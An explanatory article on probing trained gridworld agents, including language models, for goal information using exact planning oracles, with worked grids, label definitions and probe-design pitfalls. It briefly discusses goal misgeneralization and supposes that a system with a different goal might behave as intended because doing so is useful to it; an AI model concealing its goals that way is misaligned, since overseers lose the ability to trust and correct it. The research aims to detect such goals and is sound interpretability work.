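# Probing trained agents for goal information with exact planning oracles

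## What is tested, and the parts of the test

Probing for goal information tests what a trained agent's neural network holds about the agent's goal. The agent is a program that picks moves on a small grid. Because the grid is small, a search algorithm can work out exactly how many moves remain to the goal from every cell, and which moves bring the agent closer. Researchers train a probe, a small separate model, to predict these values from the numbers inside the agent's network. They then score its predictions against the exact values on grids that were not in the probe's training data.

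The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the internals of trained models as well as their output. Part of the interest comes from AI safety, where people want to determine confidently which goal a system pursues. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for this yet.

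### The gridworld and the agent

A gridworld is a board of square cells. Some cells are walls, the rest are open, and one open cell is the goal. A state is one complete situation on the board. If nothing moves except the agent, the agent's cell is the whole state. The agent has four actions: up, down, left and right. An action moves the agent one cell if the next cell is open and leaves it in place if that cell is a wall. The moves are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Extra objects can add information to the state. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a key and a locked door to a 9×9 grid. Each state there also records whether the agent carries the key and whether the door is open, so the grid's 39 walkable cells give 142 states.

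Here is a much smaller grid, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for a wall:

```
    0 1 2 3 4
0   # # # # #
1   # A # G #
2   # _ # _ #
3   # _ _ _ #
4   # # # # #
```

Ignoring walls, A and G are 2 apart in Manhattan distance (rows plus columns), but the agent needs six moves to reach G: two down, two right, two up. This number of moves is the distance-to-goal, written d\*(s, g) for a state s and a goal g. The optimal-action set A\*(s, g) contains every action that reduces the distance-to-goal by one. Here it contains only "down", but in an open room with the goal above and to the right, it would contain both "up" and "right". A planning oracle is a search procedure that returns the exact distance and the optimal actions from any state. Detour states are cells, such as the one marked A, where walls make the true distance longer than the Manhattan distance.

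The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An optimal policy for the grid above can be drawn as six arrows, one for each open cell other than the goal.

Some agents learn their policy through reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts a network so that actions leading to reward become more likely. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained image-processing networks this way on 8×8 mazes, with a new maze in every episode. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of +1 and ended the episode, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1, so shorter routes earned more. The six-move route above earns 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and one needless step back and forth reduces that to 0.3. Such a network receives images and rewards, but no statement of what the goal is.

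A language model, by contrast, can receive the goal in words. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the grid as text, an explanation of its symbols and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model wrote its reasoning, then named one action. By the end of its reasoning, the model gives nearly all the probability to a single answer, so they estimated its policy by counting how often it chose each action over repeated runs.

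### Activations and probes

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on to later layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, every token has 2,880 activations at each layer. A token is a unit of text, which in this setup is one grid cell or a piece of a word. A researcher has to choose which layer to read, and which token or patch of the board.

The probe takes those activations as input and a label from the planning oracle as its target. The agent's own weights stay frozen throughout. A linear probe computes one weighted sum per output,

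ŷ = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, and fitting the probe means finding the w and b that give the smallest error on the labels. Such a model can be tiny. Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), read an agent trained by reward on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with linear probes of as few as 160 parameters.

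If the probe predicts the label on data it was not trained on, the label is decodable from the activations. Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that researchers have taken a good score as a sign that the representation is of high quality, or that the information in it is readable or extractable. None of these interpretations explains what the rest of the network does with the information.

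### Four claims about a goal

A high probe score invites several conclusions, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

- the activations contain the goal's location;
- the activations contain the distance to the goal;
- the activations contain the best action;
- the agent acts in order to reach the goal.

A probe can give direct evidence of whether a trained agent contains information about location, distance and best action, if "contain" means that the information can be decoded from the agent. But a score for one of these can be mistaken for evidence of another.

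A network might represent the goal's location, such as row 1, column 3, without representing how many moves away it is. But in a fixed maze the distance depends only on which two cells are involved, so a flexible probe that can identify both cells can learn the distances itself, as a lookup table. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, found that a trained probe can recover exact maze distances from any representation that preserves the goal's identity, however poorly that representation reflects the maze's geometry. They instead used a fixed formula that adds up distances by way of landmark cells and takes the smallest sum.

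In the small grid above, a probe can succeed even more easily if the goal is always in the same corner. The goal's location is then constant, so a probe can get it right every time without using the activations. The distance test is hardly better, because the six cells from which the agent can still move are all at different distances from the goal. A network that encoded only the agent's position would pass both tests. A probe's score can be evidence of goal information only if goals and walls vary across the data.

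Distance and best action are also separate pieces of information, and neither determines the other. In the bottom row, the best action is "right" at both columns 1 and 2, but the distances are 4 and 3, so the agent cannot infer the distance from the action. An agent that knows only that its distance is 4 cannot tell which neighbouring cell has a distance of 3. To find out, it would need to compare its neighbours or use an equivalent shortcut.

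The claim about the best action is almost guaranteed to hold for a competent agent. The output layer computes the move from the last activations, so if the agent nearly always moves optimally, an optimal move must be decodable just before the output. The result is more informative when the probe uses earlier layers, predicts the best action several moves ahead, or is tested in states where the agent makes mistakes.

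The claim that the agent acts in order to reach the goal is causal, because it requires that information about the goal drive the choice of move. A network can carry information that its later layers do not use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that probing can establish that a property is encoded but not that the model uses it. They also warn against concluding from a poor score that the property is absent. They consider probes most useful for producing hypotheses, which researchers then test by altering the activations.

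### What behaviour leaves open

Why look inside at all, when one could simply watch where the agent goes?

An agent can make the same bad move for different reasons. Okcu and colleagues distinguish three: the agent represents the current state wrongly, it prefers the wrong outcome, or it has the right information but that information fails to determine its action. If the agent at A in the small grid pushes right, into the wall, it may be heading for G and have missed the wall, or it may have registered the wall but be following a habit of moving right. *Introducing Project Telos*, an early post on Arghal and colleagues' project, describes a real case that is just as hard to interpret. In a language model's policy, the arrows of two adjacent cells pointed at each other, so an agent following them would move back and forth forever. The arrows were sensible across much of the rest of the grid,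 which makes it unclear whether to call the policy goal-directed.

Success is also ambiguous, because two goals can call for the same actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on mazes where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" earn the same reward in all of these mazes. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent navigated competently to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's ability to solve mazes carried over to the new situation but the intended goal did not. An agent can also pursue more than one goal. Mini and colleagues, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), studied a network from the same work that was trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5×5 area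 at the top right. In some new mazes it went to the corner, and in others it went to the cheese.

It is fair to object that these results are behavioural, and that good behavioural experiments can reveal a lot without a probe. Moving the cheese was enough to settle the question. Brown and Young took the approach much further. They put two objects into a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. A model with one score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-out pairs.

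These tests require somebody to think of the rival goal and build a situation in which an agent pursuing it would act differently. In CoinRun, a platform game that Langosco and colleagues also used, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, during training. An agent that later ran past a displaced coin might have been heading right or heading for a tall wall, and it took further experiments to favour "right". In principle, an observer who can design any environment could identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone, but only if the agent is optimal and generalises perfectly. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet those conditions. They also suggest that a system with a different goal may behave as intended because doing so is useful to it.

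*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contains a related argument about beliefs. An observer has a fair idea of an animal's drives, such as the drive for food, and can use them to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations of the two fit the same action.

Activations offer a second source of evidence here, because a planning oracle accepts any cell as the goal. If the cheese and the corner are in different places, researchers can compute the distances to each and see which set a probe recovers better from the activations. Arghal and colleagues consider this kind of case in their project post, where they suggest that an agent that looks incompetent might still encode a coherent distance to some other target.

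### Why the grids are small and fully visible

The simplest reason to use a small grid is that a 15×15 grid has at most 225 cells, so a search can quickly find the true number of remaining steps. For most tasks that people care about, nobody can work out that number.

With full visibility, the agent sees the whole board at every move, so it doesn't need to remember earlier views, guess at hidden cells, or weigh exploring against heading straight for the goal. If part of the board were hidden, a step into a dead end might be reasonable exploration, but an oracle with the complete map would still mark it as an error. Arghal and colleagues tried a version in which fog covered cells until the agent came within three cells of them. GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, ran into walls and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, showed much of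 the same behaviour, though they did not see it run into walls. They could no longer tell inability from a lack of goal-directedness, and left the foggy version for later work.

Okcu and colleagues send the model no record of earlier moves. The model therefore works from the current state alone, which is exactly what the oracle's label describes.

### The procedure from start to finish

1. Collect states. Researchers either let the agent walk and record where it goes, which gives on-policy states, or list every open cell of every grid and place the agent on each in turn. Any filter, a rule that drops some states or episodes, comes in here and can change the result.

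2. Compute the labels. For each state the planning oracle returns the distance-to-goal and the optimal-action set.

3. Record the activations. The frozen agent processes each state, and the researchers store the numbers at the layers and positions they have chosen. For a model that reasons in text this includes a choice of moment. Arghal and colleagues read GPT-OSS-20B at layers 7, 15 and 23, both just before the reasoning and just after it.

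4. Fit the probe to predict the labels from the stored activations.

5. Test it on data it has not seen, preferably on whole grids. Okcu and colleagues worked with a single layout and held back 20% of its states. That stops the probe from memorising a state, but every test state still lies in the maze on which they fitted the probe.

6. Compare the score with baselines, the scores a probe gets without the trained agent's activations or with activations that should carry nothing learned. An average error of three steps means little until one knows how far off a guess from the Manhattan distance would be.

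7. Intervene. The researchers change the activations, for instance by swapping in those from a board with the goal elsewhere, and check whether the agent now makes a different move.

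## Computing distance and optimal-action labels by search

The simplest planning oracle for a small grid is breadth-first search, which explores a board in order of distance from a starting point. Researchers start it at the goal and follow moves backward, because a single run then gives the distance-to-goal of every cell:

1. Give the goal cell the distance 0 and put it in a queue.
2. Take the cell at the front of the queue and call its distance k.
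3. Find every cell from which one legal move leads to this cell. If such a cell has no distance yet, give it k + 1 and put it at the back of the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

The search removes all cells at distance k from the queue before any cell at distance k + 1, so the first number a cell receives is the smallest possible. A cell that has no number when the search ends cannot reach the goal and gets no label.

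### A worked grid

This example uses a 5×5 grid with the goal at (3,5) and walls at (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4). Coordinates are (row, column), counted from 1 at the top left, and the edge of the grid acts as a wall.

```
     1    2    3    4    5
1    _    _    _    _    _
2    _    _    _    #    _
3    _    _    _    #    G
4    _    _    _    #    _
5    _    _    _    _    _
```

Starting from the goal, the search assigns distance 1 to (2,5) and (4,5), then distance 2 to the two right-hand corners. It continues around both ends of the wall, and the two fronts meet at (3,3), six moves from the goal. The search reaches (3,1) last.

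```
     1    2    3    4    5
1    6    5    4    3    2
2    7    6    5    #    1
3    8    7    6    #    0
4    7    6    5    #    1
5    6    5    4    3    2
```

The optimal actions follow from this table. If T(s, a) is the cell that action a leads to from s, then

A\*(s, g) = { a : d\*(T(s, a), g) = d\*(s, g) − 1 }.

With U, D and R for up, down and right, the sets are:

```
     1    2    3    4    5
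1    R    R    R    R    D
2    UR   UR   U    #    D
3    UDR  UDR  UD   #    G
4    DR   DR   D    #    U
5    R    R    R    R    U
```

At (3,3) the Manhattan distance is 2 and the true distance is 6. Both UP and DOWN are optimal because the two routes around the wall are equally long. At (2,3) the Manhattan distance is 3, the true distance is 5, and only UP is optimal. Moving from (3,3) to (2,3) thus brings an agent closer to the goal but increases its Manhattan distance. An agent that only made moves that reduced its Manhattan distance would get stuck at (3,3). All nine open cells to the left of the wall in rows 2 to 4 are detour states.

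Seven of the 21 cells other than the goal have more than one optimal action. If a dataset stored only UP for (3,3), it would count DOWN as an error, though DOWN is also optimal. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing the probability equally among the optimal actions, so each gets 1/|A\*(s, g)|. Arghal and colleagues define their optimal policy the same way and count any optimal action as correct. Other researchers drop tied states, which can change a result.

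### From distance to value

Reinforcement learning usually works with value, the total reward that an agent can expect from a state if it acts optimally from then on. If every move costs 1, the value is the distance with a minus sign:

V\*(s, g) = −d\*(s, g).

Many training set-ups also discount the future. They multiply a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The same cost of 1 per move then gives

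V\*(s, g) = −(1 − γ^d\*(s, g)) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the values of (2,3) and (3,3) are about −4.10 and −4.69 instead of −5 and −6. Discounting doesn't change which cell is better, so the optimal actions stay the same, but it makes the differences in value smaller farther from the goal. The value drops by 0.59 from distance 5 to 6, but by only 0.12 from distance 20 to 21, so a probe that predicts discounted values can confuse far-off cells with little effect on its score. An average error in discounted value is therefore not comparable with an average error in moves.

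### Larger states and other searches

Breadth-first search also works when a state includes more than the agent's cell, as long as it searches over complete states. Hyeon and colleagues built a 4×4 grid with a red cube, a blue cube and an agent that can pick up and place them. A state records where everything is and what the agent holds, which makes 4,352 reachable states. A goal names a cube and a cell, for example "red cube at the top left", so there are 32 goals. Many states satisfy each goal, because the positions of the agent and the other cube can vary, and the search starts by giving all of these states distance 0. If the agent is two cells from the red cube and the cube is three cells from its target, the distance is normally 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, where the last 2 counts picking up and placing the cube. The search also gives correct distances in more complicated cases, such as when the agent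 is holding the wrong cube.

In grids with keys and doors, the search must also track whether the agent has the key. In one of the grids that Arghal and colleagues use, a locked door blocks the way to the goal until the agent has collected a key. A search over cells alone would find no route because it would treat the door as a wall. Searching over pairs of cell and key status finds the route and labels the moves towards the key as optimal, even where they lead away from the goal.

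For a single pair of start and goal, A\* search, whose name is unrelated to the optimal-action set A\*(s, g), can be faster. It runs forward from the start and always extends the partial route with the smallest n + h, where n is the number of moves made so far and h is an estimate of the number remaining. If h never exceeds the true number remaining, the search is guaranteed to return a shortest route. The Manhattan distance meets this condition because each move changes the row or the column by one, and walls never shorten a route. Arghal and colleagues used A\* search with this estimate to derive their optimal policy, and used the length of the A\* route as the label for their distance probe.

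A\* search saves the most work in open rooms, where its distance estimate is accurate. It is less suited to labelling every cell of a grid, because it would need one run per cell. It also returns only one route, so finding every optimal action at (3,3) would require the distances from the neighbouring cells, which backward breadth-first search already computes.

Both methods assume deterministic moves. On a slippery floor, where UP sometimes moves the agent sideways, no fixed number of moves leads to the goal. The label then has to be an expected value, and the standard method is value iteration. It starts with the value 0 everywhere, keeps the goal at 0, and repeatedly updates every other state:

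V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [r + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each, and r is the reward for the step. In the 5×5 grid, with no slipping, r = −1 and γ = 1, each sweep over the board gives correct values one step further from the goal. After eight sweeps the result is the distance table with minus signs, which breadth-first search produces in a single pass.

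Adding exact distances can still give an inexact estimate. Sakib and colleagues compute landmark distances by breadth-first search and add them up, but the sum can be too large. Suppose the only landmark in the 5×5 grid is the corner (1,5). The estimate for (2,3) is 3 + 2 = 5, which is correct. The estimate for (4,3) is 5 + 2 = 7, but the true distance is 5 because the shortest route goes around the bottom of the wall.

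### Why a distance label cannot replace an action label

Two states can be equally far from the goal and need different actions. In the 5×5 grid, (2,3) and (4,3) are both five moves away, but the only optimal action is UP at one and DOWN at the other. A distance probe normally predicts only the distance from the agent's current cell, and it could do that perfectly from activations that contain no information about the optimal action.

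Hyeon and colleagues prove a closely related result, in which the state stays fixed and the goal varies. Their simplest example is a number line, where an agent at position s can step to s + 1 or s − 1. Suppose the goal g is one of these two positions. An encoding that keeps only |s − g| gives the exact distance, and hence the exact value, but it doesn't show which way to step, because both positions are one step away. An encoding that keeps the signed difference s − g gives both the distance and the action.

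They turn this into two measures. Let S be the state, G the goal, Z the encoding, A the optimal action and V the optimal value. Then

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, Z) and Δ_V = I(V; G | S, Z),

where I is conditional mutual information. Δ_A is the amount that the goal would still add to one's knowledge of the best action, for someone who already knew the state and the encoding. If it is 0, the encoding is action-sufficient. Δ_V measures the same thing for the value, and an encoding with Δ_V = 0 is value-sufficient. For such an encoding they prove that

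Δ_A = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V).

The first term is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the value is known. Uncertainty can remain because goals with the same value can lie in different directions. The second term is the part of this uncertainty that the encoding removes. An encoding that captures the value perfectly need not remove any of it.

In the cube grid they could compute these quantities without estimation error, because breadth-first search gave them the optimal value and the optimal actions for every pair of state and goal. They kept 120,960 pairs after removing trivial and degenerate ones. Four encodings mark out the range:

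| What the encoding keeps | Missing about value, Δ_V | Missing about action, Δ_A |
|---|---|---|
| Full displacements, agent to cube and cube to target | 0 | 0 |
| Only the signs of these displacements | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Only the two distances | 0 | 0.08 |
| Only the optimal value | 0 | 0.23 |

They then tested how well an agent could act on each encoding. The agent received the state and the encoding, and chose its action by averaging the optimal actions over all goals the encoding could represent. Across a library that also included 2,000 randomly built encodings, the agent's success rate followed Δ_A much more closely than Δ_V.

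The row for the signs matters most for probing. This encoding shows that the cube is up and to the left, but not how far away it is. An agent using it would act almost optimally, yet a distance probe on the encoding would do badly. A poor distance score for a competent agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks information about its goal. It is less clear how far this applies to mazes, because the cube grid has no inner walls. At (2,3) in the 5×5 grid, the goal is down and to the right, but the only optimal action is UP. An agent that reliably gets around walls needs more than the direction of the goal, though it still may not need the number of remaining moves.

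The result also requires the encoding to depend on both state and goal. If an encoding of the goal alone gives the correct value from every state, it must distinguish all goals, because the value is 0 only at the goal itself. An agent's activations usually depend on both state and goal, so they can lose information about direction.

Hyeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. On a simulated task with three cubes, a system succeeded 16% of the time when its goal encoding was trained to predict value, and 41% of the time when the encoding was trained together with the policy. Poor value estimates don't obviously explain the gap, because in a separate test on cube tasks the learned values rose towards the goal on most steps of an optimal route. The small grid is still cleaner evidence, because its values were exact rather than learned.

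### The researcher chooses the goal

A planning oracle computes the exact distance from a state to a given goal on a given map, but this distance does not show whether the agent pursues that goal.

If two possible goals always coincided in training, oracle labels computed on the training levels cannot distinguish them. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. Its policy was a decision tree small enough to read. The tree solved the level by checking for objects at particular positions, and the agent had not learned to seek the goal in general. Training with the goal and lava in varying places produced a policy that solved the varied levels. In the original level, an oracle for "the goal object" and an oracle for "the top right corner" return the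 same distance and the same actions in every state, so no probe score on those states can favour one goal over the other.

Moving the goal object separates the labels, but not always enough to tell two possible goals apart. Suppose that an agent trained on the 5×5 grid may be heading either for the goal object or for the cell (3,5), where the object used to be. A researcher moves the object to the corner (5,5). From (3,3) the distance is 4 to the object and 6 to the old cell. From (4,1) it is 5 and 7, and from (5,3) it is 2 and 4. In rows 3 to 5 to the left of the wall, the difference is always 2, because a shortest route to the old cell passes through the corner. A linear probe can account for a constant difference by changing its term b, so it fits both sets of labels equally well on these states. States in the top row distinguish the two goals. From (1,3) the distance is 6 to the object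 but only 4 to the old cell.

### When the agent has seen only part of the map

The true map is the wrong reference for an agent that has not seen all of it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, handle this by running the search on the agent's own map. Their language-model agents move on 5×5 grids, see only the four adjacent cells, and receive a record of everything seen so far. For each possible action the label is

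V(s, a) = −d_M(s)(s_a, g),

where s_a is the cell that the action leads to and d_M(s) is the shortest distance on the map M(s) known at that moment. Unseen cells count as free. Each state thus has one label per action, and the labels can change whenever the agent discovers a wall.

In the example grid, an agent starts at (3,3), knows where the goal is, and sees the wall at (3,4). The goal is 4 moves away on the agent's map, but 6 on the true map. The agent goes up to (2,3) and discovers the wall at (2,4). It has never seen (4,4), so going back down and around looks as short as going over the top, and UP and DOWN both have the label −4. On the true map only UP is optimal, so an agent that turned back would appear to be wandering if judged by that map.

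Robotics has long used a similar method. *PHA* (2011), a paper on finding shortest paths in unknown terrain, describes D\*-lite, an algorithm in which a robot follows its current path and recalculates the shortest path from wherever it is.

But counting unseen cells as free is an optimistic choice. Luo and colleagues instruct the model in their prompt to assume neither that an unknown cell is free nor that it is blocked. At (2,3), the route over the top crosses three unseen cells and the route round the bottom crosses two, so a cautious agent might have reason to prefer DOWN where the labels show a tie. The label is the exact distance if all unseen cells are free, not the expected number of moves for an agent that weighs the risk of hidden walls. Computing that expected number would require an assumption about how likely walls are.

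### Labels from the agent's own later moves

Exact labels take a lot of computation in Sokoban, even when the board is fully visible. Four boxes and an agent on an 8×8 board have up to about 38 million arrangements, compared with 22 states in the 5×5 grid. A computer can search one such board, but a probe's dataset may draw on thousands. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves every board in time polynomial in its size.

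*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses labels that require no search. For each square, one label gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another gives the direction in which the next box will leave it. Either label can also be "never". The researchers run the agent to the end of the episode and derive the labels from what it did. This suits their question of whether the agent forms plans, because the agent can have a plan even if it is a bad one.

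Suppose an agent at (3,3) in the 5×5 grid is about to go round the bottom of the wall. Labels based on the agent's later moves mark (4,3) as "from above" and (2,3) as "never", while the oracle's labels rank both routes equally. The researcher doesn't have to name a goal to compute the move-based labels, which is useful when the goal is in doubt. However, a probe can score well on them even if the agent has no goal. For example, if an agent always keeps a wall on its right, its path can be predicted from the board whether or not it is trying to reach a goal.

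Arghal and colleagues used both kinds of label on the same model. They computed distance labels with A\* search, but labeled their plan probe's data with up to ten actions that the model went on to take. The model chose its actions partly at random, so one run shows only one of its possible futures. If such an agent were equally likely to choose UP or DOWN at (3,3), no probe could predict its move more than half the time before the choice was made.

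Where no planner exists, researchers can also estimate value from the agent's own behaviour. Luo and colleagues studied grids and a simulated web shop. In the shop, they scored each click by letting the model continue from it 40 times and averaging the final rewards. The score depends on how well the model shops after the click, so a good product can get a low score because the model tends to mishandle the purchase. The score is also noisy, since with rewards between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average over 40 runs can be as large as 0.08.

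For an agent that nearly always moves optimally, oracle labels and labels from its own future behavior mostly agree, apart from ties. They differ where the agent makes mistakes. For example, if the oracle label at (2,3) is UP but an agent with full sight of the board goes DOWN, the label from its own behavior is DOWN. A probe that predicts UP there has found information about the route to the goal that did not determine the agent's move.

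## Designing the probe

The same activations and oracle labels can produce a high or low score, depending on what the probe has to output, how much it can compute by itself, where in the network it reads, and how researchers split the data and count errors. Some of these choices unintentionally bias the result towards a positive finding.

### What the probe has to predict

The simplest target is a single number, the distance-to-goal. A linear probe predicts it as d̂ = w · h + b, and fitting minimises the average squared error over n training states:

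(1/n) Σ (d\*(s, g) − d̂(s))².

A probe can instead output one number for each possible move. Luo and colleagues use

V̂(s) = W h(s) + b,

where W has one row of weights for each of the four directions. In the 5×5 grid with a wall in front of the goal, the labels at (2,3) are −4 for UP, −6 for DOWN and −6 for LEFT. RIGHT runs into the wall and gets no label. Luo and colleagues score the probe by whether the best move gets the highest predicted value. They reason that a model may measure value in some other way than by counting moves, but that better moves should still come out ahead.

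Ranking is also preferable here because a move to an open cell always changes the distance by exactly one. (If one colours the cells like a chessboard, every move changes the colour, so the distance alternates between odd and even.) From a cell at distance d, an optimal move therefore has the label −(d − 1) and any other legal move has −(d + 1). A probe that outputs −d for every direction is never off by more than one move, but its output contains no information about which way to go.

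A probe with four fixed outputs doesn't work when the number of possible actions varies. In their simulated web shop, Luo and colleagues take the activations at the text that names each product, subtract one product's activations from another's, and train a linear classifier on the difference to predict which click has the higher estimated value.

To test for the best action directly, the probe outputs a score z_a for each action, with z = Wh + b, and converts the scores into probabilities:

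p(a | h) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

If the target is the equal split among optimal actions that Hyeon and colleagues use, the cross-entropy loss for one state is

L = −(1/|A\*|) Σ_{a ∈ A\*} log p(a | h).

At (3,3), where UP and DOWN are both optimal, the lowest possible loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69, which the probe reaches by giving each move a probability of one half. The lowest possible average over the whole 5×5 grid is about 0.27, so a loss above zero doesn't necessarily mean the probe is missing anything. The loss also penalises uneven probabilities among optimal moves. A probe that gives UP 98% and DOWN 1% at (3,3) has a loss of 2.3, although it puts 99% of its probability on optimal moves. The more lenient loss −log Σ_{a ∈ A\*} p(a | h) penalises only the probability outside the optimal set.

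Okcu and colleagues use a simpler method in one of their controls. They fit the probe to a single planner-optimal action per state, and at evaluation they can count any action on a shortest path as correct. The weakness is that the choice of action can depend on how the planner breaks ties. If the planner always lists UP before DOWN, the probe trains partly on that order.

The most demanding target is the distance to the goal from every cell at once. Luo and colleagues fit 25 linear outputs to the activations at one token, one output for each cell of a 5×5 grid, and leave known obstacles out of the loss. This tests for information about the whole board, including cells the agent does not occupy. The Manhattan distance from cell (r, c) to the goal is |r − r_g| + |c − c_g|. If the activations contain one indicator for each possible goal row and goal column, a weighted sum of these indicators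 gives that distance exactly, so the probe succeeds on most cells using only the goal's location. The length of a detour depends jointly on the goal and the walls, and no weighted sum of separate indicators for them gives it in general. Luo and colleagues therefore report the error on detour cells separately.

### Linear, two-layer and local probes

A linear probe sounds too simple to cheat, but it has one weight per activation. With the 2,880 activations of a GPT-OSS-20B token, it has 2,881 adjustable numbers per output and can usually fit any labels on that many states perfectly, random ones included. Ridge regression limits this by adding a penalty on the weights:

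minimise Σ_i ‖y_i − W h_i − b‖² + λ‖W‖².

Here y_i is the label for state i, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how strongly the fit penalizes large weights. Researchers usually rescale the activations to a common spread first, because otherwise the penalty falls hardest on activations with small values. They choose λ on data not used in the fit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) chooses λ separately for each fold, which is one division of the data into a part for fitting and a part for scoring.

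A two-layer probe puts a hidden layer in between:

ŷ = W₂ max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

A probe with a hidden layer can respond to combinations, such as "the goal is to the right and there is a wall in the way", even if the agent's network represents only the two separate facts. Arghal and colleagues use 1,024 hidden units, which gives their probe about three million weights.

The format of the input matters as much as the number of layers. To decode a map of the board, Arghal and colleagues give the probe the activations together with the coordinates x and y of one cell. The probe then classifies that cell as wall, open, agent, goal or padding, which fills smaller boards up to 15×15. Their two-layer probe did far better than their linear one, and they take this as a sign that the model encodes the map non-linearly. But a linear probe with this input computes, for each label k,

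z_k = w_k · h + u_k x + v_k y + b_k.

On any one board, w_k · h is a constant, so each label's score is a plane over the board, with the same tilt on every board. Picking the highest plane at each cell divides the board into at most five regions with straight borders. No choice of weights can mark scattered walls this way, even if the activations encode every wall linearly. Luo and colleagues gave each cell its own weights, and their linear probe recovered most of the observed map from the same model. Their boards were smaller and their prompt listed the known cells, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the probe's input format probably explains at least part of the gap.

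Some networks keep the layout of the board in their activations, which allows a much smaller probe. The Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* has 32 activations for each square at each layer. A 1×1 probe reads only the 32 activations at one square and predicts one of five labels for it. It has 32 × 5 = 160 weights and uses the same weights at every square. Such a probe cannot work out a route, because all it has about the rest of the board is what the agent's network has already brought to that square. The researchers also tried 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 patches. Larger patches helped a probe on the raw board much more than they helped the probe on the agent's activations, which suggests that the agent stores most of the information needed to predict a square's label at the square itself.

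The researchers also tried a probe on all 64 squares at once, with 10,240 weights, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. It did only slightly better than the same probe on the raw board. The activations may still contain the plan in a form that this probe cannot read. If each square holds an arrow, finding the fourth move means following three arrows from the agent's square, and a weighted sum can't do that. The researchers conclude only that the agent does not plan by storing a list of numbered future actions.

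### Why a powerful probe can compute the answer itself

When the board is fully visible, it alone determines the distance to the goal, so a large enough network can learn to compute that distance from the raw board. A large probe could therefore score well by computing distances itself, even if the agent's activations held a copy of the board and nothing about distances.

The activations cannot contain more information about the distance than the network's input does, because the network computes them from that input. A probe can show that the network has put this information into a form that a simple readout can decode, and how simple the readout is forms part of the finding.

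Extra capacity often brings a probe little benefit. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as probes with hidden layers and were less able to fit arbitrary labels. The larger probes were more accurate on a harder grammatical task. Redesigning them could make them less prone to fitting arbitrary labels with a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, often did not have this effect.

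One can also build a probe without fitting weights to individual labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) takes the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups of examples and applies this direction unchanged to other data. For a gridworld, the groups could be boards with the goal to the left and boards with the goal to the right. Such a probe raises hardly any concern about capacity, but it can only find information that lies along one direction.

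### Decoding a whole plan

Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the next ten actions together. Their decoder, a small Transformer, takes the activations of three tokens and compresses each from 2,880 numbers to 1,024. It then uses ten learned vectors, one for each step of the plan, to select and combine information from the three tokens. A final layer turns each result into probabilities for the four actions.

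The decoder outputs all ten steps at once. An autoregressive decoder would produce one action at a time and take its own earlier outputs as input. The two differ in what the prediction for step t can depend on:

- one-shot: p(a_t | h)
- autoregressive: p(a_t | h, a₁, …, a_{t−1})

If an autoregressive decoder always picks its most probable action, its earlier outputs add no information about the agent, because it computed them from the same activations, but they do let it compute more. Agents tend to keep going straight and seldom turn back, so once the decoder has output UP, it can continue with a plausible route even if the activations determine only the first move. The plan's coherence then comes from what the decoder learned about typical routes. The problem is worse if the researchers feed in the agent's true earlier actions during the test, because those reveal where the corridors run.

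A decoder that outputs all moves at once can still infer later moves from earlier ones, though less easily. If the first move is decodable, the decoder can learn what usually follows it. Transformer decoders also commonly let their output steps exchange information internally, which restores some of the computation that one-shot output is meant to prevent.

A one-shot decoder predicts each step separately, so its score can understate how much of the plan the activations contain. Suppose an agent at (3,3) is equally likely to go over the top of the wall or round the bottom. The one-shot decoder may output UP followed by DOWN, which matches neither route, while an autoregressive decoder would output one of the two routes and be right half the time. However, a high one-shot score is stronger evidence that the activations contain the plan than a high autoregressive score.

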